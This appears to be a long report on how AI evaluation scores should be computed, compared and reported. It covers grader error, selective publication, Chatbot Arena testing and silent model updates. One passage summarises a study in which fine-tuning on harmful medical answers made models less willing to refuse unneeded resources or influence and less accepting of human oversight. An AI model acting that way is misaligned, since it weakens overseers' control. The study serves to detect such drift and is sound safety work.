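A reader who knows only that A got 170 right and B got 160 can still work out limits on how many questions the models disagreed on. The number is at least 10, if A got everything right that B did, and at most 66, if they never failed the same question. The standard error of the gap is therefore between 1.6 and 4.1 points. A's lead would be significant at the low end of that range but not at the high end, so the reader can't tell from the averages alone whether it is significant.

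Sometimes both extremes lead to the same conclusion. Vellum reproduces OpenAI's launch figures for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems: 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Opus 5. These percentages match 40, 36 and 30 right answers out of 41. If the models were scored on 41 problems, with one attempt at each, Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 is only four problems. That lead can't be significant, because the lowest p-value any overlap in their answers could give is 0.125. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is significant at either extreme.

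On larger tests, the usual approach is to treat the models' scores as independent. This is normally cautious, because the same items tend to be hard for different models. Chandrahas did this with the MMLU scores of nine models from 2024. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models with adjacent ranks, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant. Some of these gaps might have been significant if item-level results had been used. No calculation from averages can correct for differences in how the evaluators ran the tests.

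### Publishing item-level results

An evaluator can solve this by publishing their existing scores in a table with one row per item and one column per model. Anyone can then calculate the paired interval, account for groups of questions, or compare a new model with all the old ones. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with the scores of all 19 models on every item, so readers can recalculate its results without running a model.

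*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making the release of item-level data the norm and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Such data can also reveal faults in a test. In one set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles, the items fell into three clusters that largely matched which animal was the right answer. Some of the differences between models may therefore have come from a preference for certain answers, such as "wolf", rather than skill at deduction.

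The main objection is that releasing items, or responses that repeat them, can put a secret test into the training data of future models. The paper replies that evaluators can hold some items back, give access only to verified researchers, or publish after an embargo. It also argues that developers can filter out test items more easily when they know which items to look for. That helps with public benchmarks, but a test that depends on secrecy loses its value once its questions are public. Epoch AI puts its logs behind a CAPTCHA to block automated collectors, and for FrontierMath it shows the models' work on only ten public questions.

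Readers can compare two models using only a code for each item and the marks, without the text of the questions. Publishing the marks still carries some risk, because a developer that has recorded the questions could use the marks to work out the answer key. For the most sensitive tests, an evaluator could publish only four counts for each pair of models, such as "both right 150, only A 20, only B 10, neither 18". These counts are enough to calculate the paired interval and don't identify any question.

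## Errors the usual confidence interval leaves out

Suppose Model A takes a second 198-question science test, which asks for written explanations. An automated grader (a language model that marks another model's answers) passes 170 of the answers. The usual formula gives the same standard error as before, 2.5 points. That figure covers the choice of questions and the randomness of individual answers, but not anything that affects a whole run, such as a fault at the hosting company. It also assumes the grader's marks are correct, so it leaves out the possibility that another reasonable grader might have passed only 155 answers.

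The evaluator also chose the prompt wording, the code that extracts and counts the answers, and which results to publish, and the usual interval leaves out all of these choices. They can matter a good deal. Reuel and colleagues compared groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and found differences above a 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. The organisations used the same benchmark, so the choice of questions probably explains little of this.

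### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined error "total evaluation error". The method comes from psychometrics, where researchers use it to decide how many raters and questions a test needs. In a simplified form:

variance of the score = Q/n + P/v + G/g + D/(n × g) + C/(v × g) + R/(n × v × g × r)

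The evaluator uses n questions, v prompt wordings, g graders and r repeated runs. Q is the variance between questions, P is the variance between wordings, and G is the variance between graders, since some are stricter than others. D is the variance from graders disagreeing about particular answers. C is the variance from a wording making one grader stricter and another more lenient. R is the noise that remains when the evaluator repeats everything unchanged. The full version has more terms, including some for temperature.

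Adding questions shrinks only the terms divided by n. With one wording and one grader, P, G and C do not shrink, no matter how many questions the test has.

This is why more data makes an ignored error worse. Suppose that the choice of grader typically moves Model A's score by 2 points, and that the right value is the average over all reasonable graders:

| Questions | Usual 95% interval | Actual standard error | How often the interval contains the right value |
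|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | ± 4.9 points | 3.2 points | 87% |
| 1,980 | ± 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 52% |
| 19,800 | ± 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 19% |

The longer tests give a more precise estimate of the score this one grader would award. After the first two thousand questions, the interval keeps narrowing, but the score barely gets closer to the right value.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Three automated graders, each given five wordings of its instructions, judged 4,676 of these matches. Intervals based on one grader and one wording contained the right value reasonably often in samples of 100 matches, but only 78% of the time in samples of 2,000. For intervals that included the other sources of error, the rate stayed at or above 95%.

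This experiment treated the average over the same three graders and five wordings as the correct value, so the coverage figures don't show whether the graders agree with people. Messing checked that separately. When graders scored answers from 1 to 5, averaging over the whole panel raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they picked the better answer instead, agreement rose from 68.3% to 69.6%.

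### Using a small pilot to find the largest error

The evaluator estimates the parts of the formula from a small pilot in which every grader marks the same answers under every wording, more than once. If one grader is stricter on nearly everything, the difference counts towards G. If two graders pass the same number of answers but not the same ones, that counts towards D. A grader that changes its mark on a second run adds to R. A statistical program separates these effects, and the evaluator can then try different values of n, v, g and r in the formula to see which increase would reduce the error most.

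Messing tried this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with 141 responses from four models. The three terms involving graders made up 73% of the variance of the score, while prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Most responses were clearly safe, and the graders disagreed mainly about borderline ones. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by an estimated 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

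The results were different on MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no grader. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so it was best to spend money on more questions first, and on more wordings only after the questions ran out. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same budget.

The MMLU pilot also had a scoring problem. One prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that prompt. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, and an evaluator who hadn't read the responses could have mistaken this for sensitivity to wording.

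In the AILuminate application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A similar correction changes the results for agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals, which include only the variance between repeated runs, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variance between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

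The exact percentages probably won't carry over to other tests. Three graders are very few for estimating how much graders differ, and Messing warns that the recommendations depend on which graders and prompts are in the pilot. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work.) Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the graders share, so the evaluator has to compare the graders' marks with human ones to find it.

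### Checking a grader against people

Two figures describe a grader that marks answers right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the model's true accuracy:

raw score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 60% therefore gets a raw score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%, while a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets 78%. Grading errors raise the weaker model's score by 6 points and lower the stronger model's by 2, so the 20-point gap between them shrinks to 12.

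The gap shrinks by a factor of sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.6, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to whether the answer is right. An evaluator who knows both figures can recover the true accuracy:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J

For the weaker model this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6, or 60%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers that people have also marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the interval must include the uncertainty from both the test and the human-marked sample. Suppose people mark 100 other answers from the weaker model and find 60 right and 40 wrong. The raw score of 66% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, while the corrected score of 60% has a standard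 error of about 8 points. More than half of the corrected score's variance comes from the small human-marked sample, so extra human marks would reduce it more than extra questions would.

Comparing models is harder because a grader may be better at marking one model's answers than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models on MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. On mathematics questions, the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. In biology, using one model's calibration for both made the wrong model appear better, with high confidence.

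Two subjects and two small models are too few to show how often this happens. The evaluator should still have people mark a sample of each model's answers, then report J for each model and the difference between them, each with a confidence interval. If J differs between the models, each one needs its own correction. If J is low, Fiedler advises more caution about all the estimates, because changing the formula may not fix them.

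### The best of 27

An evaluator can also introduce error by choosing which score to publish. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model, and their ratings have independent errors that follow a bell curve, with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be, on average, about two standard errors too high, so the top-rated variant will look about 20 points better than it is.

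Selecting the highest-rated variant inflates its reported rating by an average of 6 points with two variants and 15 with ten. The inflation grows slowly after that, reaching only 25 points with a hundred. The usual confidence interval does not account for this inflation. With 27 variants, a nominal 95% interval around the highest rating would contain the true value only about half the time (0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.50).

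In practice, variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the real share of the lead equals the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences between variants. If the true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will look about 28 points better than the average variant, and about 14 of those points will be real. Testing many variants and keeping the best is therefore a sensible way to develop a model, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to choose the winner. A new test of the chosen variant gives an unbiased score, provided that the developer publishes the result whatever it is.

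The top score on a leaderboard can be too high even if nobody hides anything, because being first is partly luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, found the winner on that sample, and measured how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the size of the sample, they estimated the overstatement at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

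On SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries and 500 tasks, the correction lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Xu and colleagues tested the method by using half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to score it. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

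### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of its matches, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of matches from January to March 2025 to count the unreleased models that developers were testing under anonymous names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Developers could see the ratings of these variants and did not have to publish them.

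The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They tested the effect of selection by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

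The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

LMArena disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how much ratings vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlapped. It said any developer could test several variants, subject to capacity, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

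LMArena is probably closer on the size of the effect. Messing's later projection for 27 variants is 10 points at 3,464 votes per model, the median number at launch. At a median of 163 votes, it is 45 points. Each copy's rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap. But a developer that published only the 1069 rating would still have gained several places by luck, so the overlapping intervals don't refute the complaint about selection.

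Messing also projects that if one automated grader with one prompt replaced the human voters, raising the number of matches per model from 163 to 3,464 would reduce the possible gain from 27 variants only from 56 points to 41. The reduction is small because more matches don't reduce the error from the grader and the prompt.

Developers that test more variants also receive more of Arena's prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by a language model, so the result does not show an equal gain on the live site. New votes would not remove an advantage gained by training a model to suit Arena's users.

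Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. LMArena (2025) published a narrower policy in May. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score was "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, under which the score of any model tested anonymously before release is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

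Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps this rule but no longer specifies a number of votes. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the winning variant's score, but readers still can't see how many variants it beat.

### Preregistration

An evaluator can limit selective reporting by preregistering the evaluation, which means writing down the plan before seeing the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for doing this: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluator submits the plan to a repository that records the date. The final report lists and explains every departure from the plan.

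For Model A, the plan might name the questions, prompts and graders, and state how many variants the developer would test and which scores it would publish. A reader could then tell whether a result was missing. Planning can also save money, for example by showing that a test has too few questions before anyone pays to run it. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute already preregisters evaluations.

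There is little direct evidence that preregistration makes AI evaluations more accurate. Carro and colleagues applied their protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, which shows how to use it but not how much it improves results. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine learning researchers tried a simple template on an example task, and several might have produced biased estimates without the template.

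The protocol requires work at the start and continuous documentation afterwards. Carro and colleagues say it is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. They argue that it still allows exploration, because evaluators may change the plan as long as they explain the changes. The protocol seems most worthwhile when a regulator, auditor or buyer will rely on the result.

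An evaluator can try many prompts on a released model, keep the best and then register it, so a dated plan doesn't prove that the test hadn't already been run. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on tasks where the true effect was zero, using prompts and settings that had produced a false effect on an existing model. In their preregistered trial, six of seven such configurations did not produce the false effect on the next model.

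The study is about models that researchers use to classify data, but an outside evaluator could register a capability test in the same way before a model's release. Registration works less well for the developer, because it has the model before anyone else. A private registration also doesn't reveal an evaluation that the developer later decides not to publish.

### What to report about graders and selection

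Alongside the usual interval, a report should state:

- which model and version graded the answers, with its full instructions, and how much the score changed with other graders
- how many answers people also marked, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model in a comparison
- which sources of error the interval includes
- how many variants the developer tested, how it chose among them, and whether the published score comes from a new test
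- which other tests the evaluator ran and left out, and why
- where to find the preregistered plan, if there is one, and what changed

For the written science test, part of the report might read: "Three graders passed 166, 170 and 174 of Model A's 198 answers, and we report the average. The interval accounts for variation between questions and between graders, but not between prompts. We chose this variant from six by comparing them on other questions, and ran only this one on the final test. We also ran two other science tests, whose scores are in the appendix."

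A developer that does not want to describe its unreleased variants can still publish how many it tested, the range of their scores and the standard error of each score. Readers can then estimate how much of the best variant's score is due to luck.

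## The model version and the date of the run

The model behind a product name can change after release. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in March 2025, it kept the name, and Willison noted that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet". GPT-4o scores from February and April could therefore come from two different models.

### What can change behind a name

Besides snapshot names, developers often offer a general name, which leads to whichever version they currently prefer. Several things can change behind a general name:

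- The developer can switch the name to a new snapshot.
- It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds before the user's message.
- It can change a default setting, such as how much effort the model puts into reasoning.
- It can send some requests to another model, as when Opus 4.8 answers questions that Claude Fable 5 refuses.
- A fault on its servers can make the answers worse.
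- It can retire a snapshot, after which outside evaluators can no longer test it.

Some of these changes also affect people who know which snapshot they are using. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product in 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the default effort from high to medium, and on April 7 it reversed the decision after complaints. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed four days later when one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

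None of this affected customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API. But someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on March 3 and again on March 5, without setting the effort level, would have compared high effort with medium effort.

### Four dates

A score has at least four dates attached to it, and readers easily mistake one for another. For the invented Model A, they might be:

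| Date | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | Snapshot of March 10, 2026 | Identifies the version, and helps show whether the questions were public before its training |
| Run | June 2–3, 2026 | Shows which default settings and server faults could have affected the score |
| Publication | November 20, 2026 | Shows when readers first saw the result, which may be after newer models came out |
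| Benchmark version | Version 1.1, April 2026 | Identifies the questions and the answer key, which the benchmark's makers may have corrected |

Anyone who cites a live leaderboard should also give the date they looked at it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how consistently language models judge other models' answers, gives August 14, 2026 as the access date for the standings it uses. It also notes that the technical report for one of its models, Qwen3-235B, covers the original release and not the later version in the study. A reader who took scores from that report would have the scores of a different version with the same name.

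### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of a changing model, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. For one task, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June snapshot skipped the reasoning and usually just answered "No".

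All 500 numbers in this test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, after many people had taken the result as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. They ran the same test on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite, while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They thought the March and June versions of both models were guessing. Even when the March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it listed the possible divisors without doing the divisions.

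Chen and colleagues later revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that called every number composite would score 50%, so the June result fits the guessing explanation well. The March result fits it less well, because if that version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right. Narayanan and Kapoor may have seen so little skill because they had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which removes easy ones such as even numbers.

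Their more general objection was that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities mostly from pre-training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, can make the model use an ability more or less readily. In the coding task, for example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June snapshot put formatting marks around the code. The first version of the study counted those answers as failures without checking the code inside the marks.

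Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study didn't show a loss of capability, though they acknowledged that this is little comfort to someone whose software stopped working in June. Whether or not the model lost capability, the March score describes how one snapshot responded to one prompt, and it was badly wrong as a description of "GPT-4" three months later.

### Faults behind an unchanged snapshot name

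Snapshot names were enough to tell the two versions of GPT-4 apart, but they would not have revealed the three faults on Anthropic's servers in August and September 2025 that *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes.

From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. From August 25, a second fault sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. A third fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

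The effect depended on where the customer bought access. The routing fault reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. An evaluator who tested a snapshot through Anthropic could therefore have had much more reason to doubt the results than one who tested the same snapshot through Google on the same afternoon.

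Most scores from those weeks were probably close to normal. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and every one of those answers was wrong, an accuracy of 86% would fall by less than a point. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would fall to 72% under the same assumption, but many misrouted answers were surely still correct. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Long agent tasks may have been at more risk, since a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there.

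An evaluator who had recorded the run dates and the hosting company could use Anthropic's account to decide which tests to repeat, but the snapshot name alone would not be enough. Evaluators also cannot rerun a test on a snapshot that the developer has retired, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. Downloading an open-weight model avoids retirement and silent updates, although the model's scores can still vary with the software and hardware used to run it.

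### How to detect a silent change

Outside evaluators of a closed model can look for changes by asking it the same questions again later, but two runs of an unchanged model also give different results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Kaplan criticises this and similar studies because none of them reports the smallest change it could have detected.

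Kaplan's method borrows from how laboratories check a new scale. It measures disposition, or how a model tends to behave, rather than capability. One set of 30 questions tests whether a model turns down chances to gain resources or influence that its task does not require. Each question comes in six wordings, and a second language model sorts the answers.

Kaplan ran a null test to find out how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Each of 40 model set-ups answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers differed by 0.6 points on average. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance alone.

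To create changes of known strength, Kaplan then trained two small open models further on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The controls were copies of the same models trained only on the correct answers, because further training can change a model's behaviour even when the content is harmless. When all the medical answers were harmful, 84.5% of one model's answers to the self-interest questions were acceptable, compared with 96.6% for its control. That model was Qwen3.5-9B.

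Kaplan also calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. For the self-interest questions and a similar set about accepting human oversight, this was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. When a comparison showed no change, Kaplan reported how large a change it could have missed. The unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a single 3-point change is weak evidence that a developer has altered anything.

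The reasoning setting made a much larger difference. When three quarters of the medical answers were harmful, Qwen3.5-9B seemed almost unaffected as long as it reasoned before answering, with a drop of 1.2 points, within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points below its control. An evaluator who checks only the default setting could miss a change that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

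Kaplan caused all of these changes deliberately, in two small models, and did not test the method on a developer's real updates. Still, the design would carry over to capability tests. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Model A has changed since it answered 170 of 198 questions correctly. Because both runs use the same questions, only the randomness of the answers matters. If 20 of the questions could go either way, as in the earlier example, comparing two single runs would reliably detect only changes of about 4.5 points or more. With ten answers per question in each run, the smallest detectable change would be about 1.4 points. The evaluator should spread the first set of runs over several days, so that ordinary differences between servers aren't mistaken for an update.

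Comparing results question by question also helps, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total score. On the visual puzzles in the 2023 study, GPT-4's total rose by about two points between March and June, but the June snapshot failed some puzzles that the March one had solved.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model in April 2025, but the LMArena score it published at launch came from a different version, which the public could never download. The launch announcement, which Willison quoted, said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417, near the top of the leaderboard.

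LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the matches. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often small, so the fall in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality.

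Meta had some defence. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the result might not apply to the model they could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and announced policy changes.

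A careful reader could tell from the word "experimental" that there were two versions, but not how they differed or which one produced the other scores in the announcement. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on these models, advises checking that a leaderboard entry is exactly the released version before citing it. A developer could make this check easy by printing the tested version's identifier next to each score and noting whether the public can use that version.

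### An audit of 18,574 papers

Academic papers have a slower version of the same problem, because a model can be well out of date by the time a paper about it appears. To measure how often this happens, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large research index for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to read the abstracts and sort the papers, and two people checked a sample of its work.

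In the audit, Gringras and Salahshoor measured distance on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the best model available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

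To calculate the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor needed the date of each test. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could search, only 18.4% gave one. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in programming, and it did not rise over time. Where they had no date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

The size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption. An earlier run date means a comparison with weaker rivals, and so a smaller gap:

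| Run date | Median gap, in index points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The papers with stated dates may come from researchers who are more careful and use newer models. But the 180-day assumption is also probably too short. Gringras and Salahshoor chose it because it is close to the typical time between submission and publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit. So the figure of 10.45 probably overstates how outdated the models were when researchers tested them.

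The 14.84 in the top row may be the more useful figure for readers of the paper. It roughly measures how far the tested model was behind the best one on the day the paper came out, and it hardly depends on guessing the run date.

Vague model names add more uncertainty. The audit recorded GPT-3.5 or an older model as the strongest in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor used the date to guess which model "ChatGPT" meant, the median gap fell to 9.0.

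Readers who see only the abstract often can't tell that a result is about one model. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47% to 58%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the share rose over time. Among papers on models that can reason, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was on.

The audit supports the complaint that a typical paper makes claims about "AI" without giving readers enough information to work out which AI was tested and when. It does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Nobody reran the tests, and a newer model might have failed them too. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but their main analysis found no such difference.

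### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test an existing model:

| Part | Items to report |
|---|---|
| Which model | 1. exact version; 2. provider and means of access; 3. dates of the test |
| What the claim covers | 4. the model's tier within its family, and why the authors chose it; 5. whether the claim is about the best models, models in ordinary use or this tier only; 6. what the authors compared the model with |
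| How they ran it | 7. reasoning on or off; 8. reasoning effort; 9. tools and retrieval; 10. scaffold; 11. prompting |
| How they drew the conclusion | 12. sampling settings and runs per item; 13. whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits item 1, 5 or 7, and estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification instead bases rejection on a missing version or a missing date (items 1 and 3). They acknowledge the conflict but have not yet resolved it. The checklist is still a proposal and is open for comment.

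Any minimum reporting requirement should include the run date. Authors know it at the time and can state it in a few words, but readers usually can't recover it later. The model version, run date and reasoning setting would make a better minimum than either of the proposed ones. Item 5 is important too, but it calls for judgement, so it is a better question for a reviewer than for a submission form.

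For Model A, the first three items might read: "We tested the snapshot of March 10, 2026, through the developer's own API, on June 2 and 3, 2026."

### How long a result lasts

How long a score stays informative depends on the claim it supports. "This snapshot answered 170 of these 198 questions correctly on June 2 and 3" does not go out of date. "Model A scores 86%" may stop being true when the developer changes which model the name refers to. A claim about the best available AI can become false as soon as any company releases a new model.

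Model rankings go out of date quickly. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models when Meta released it, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, and has since fallen to 160th of 248. Between March 2023 and April 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 12.5 points a year. At that rate, the best score rises by as much as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 in less than eight months.

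Progress of this kind makes negative findings go out of date faster than positive ones. If a model passed a fair test in 2025, AI could do that task then, and newer models probably can too. But a failure by the best model of 2025 is little evidence of what models will be unable to do at the end of 2026. A paper that reports a failure should therefore put the model and the date in its abstract, and anyone who wants to cite it as a current limit should first run the test on a recent model.

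It is better to rerun a test of a product in use after specific events than on a fixed schedule. These events include a new snapshot, a new default setting or system prompt, a new hosting company, a corrected benchmark, and a reported fault that overlaps with the run date. After its problems in the spring of 2026, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Its customers don't see every change, so they also need a small regular check, with the same questions each time and enough repeated answers to detect the smallest drop that would matter to them. They should rerun the full test if that check shows a drop, or before a decision that depends on the score.

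## The case for outside evaluators

A full report on Model A would give the prompts, the uncertainty, the snapshot and the run date. If the developer wrote it, readers would still have to take the developer's word for all of them. The usual remedy is an outside evaluation. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Developers gain from high scores on tests of ability and from low scores on tests of danger.
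2. They make many choices that change a score, and leave some of them out of their reports.
3. Readers cannot check the results of a closed model, whose files the developer keeps private.
4. Outside tests would reveal errors.
5. Developers, buyers or governments would act on the findings.

Outside evaluators are also useful for reasons unrelated to motives. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, points out that a company's staff are a small share of the people who could test its model. Outsiders have expertise the staff lack and can respond quickly to new problems.

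### What developers gain

Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that high scores help AI companies win customers and sometimes engineers. Low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities also help companies, by saving them work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members build advanced models, a member company typically first tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping with biological weapons. If the model crosses the threshold set in the company's safety framework, the company has to add safeguards and assess whether they work.

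These two interests can bias the same score in opposite directions. A strong result on a cybersecurity test attracts customers who want to find faults in their own software, but it is also evidence that the model could help an attacker. So a reader who knows that a developer has an interest in the score still can't tell whether it is more likely to be too high or too low.

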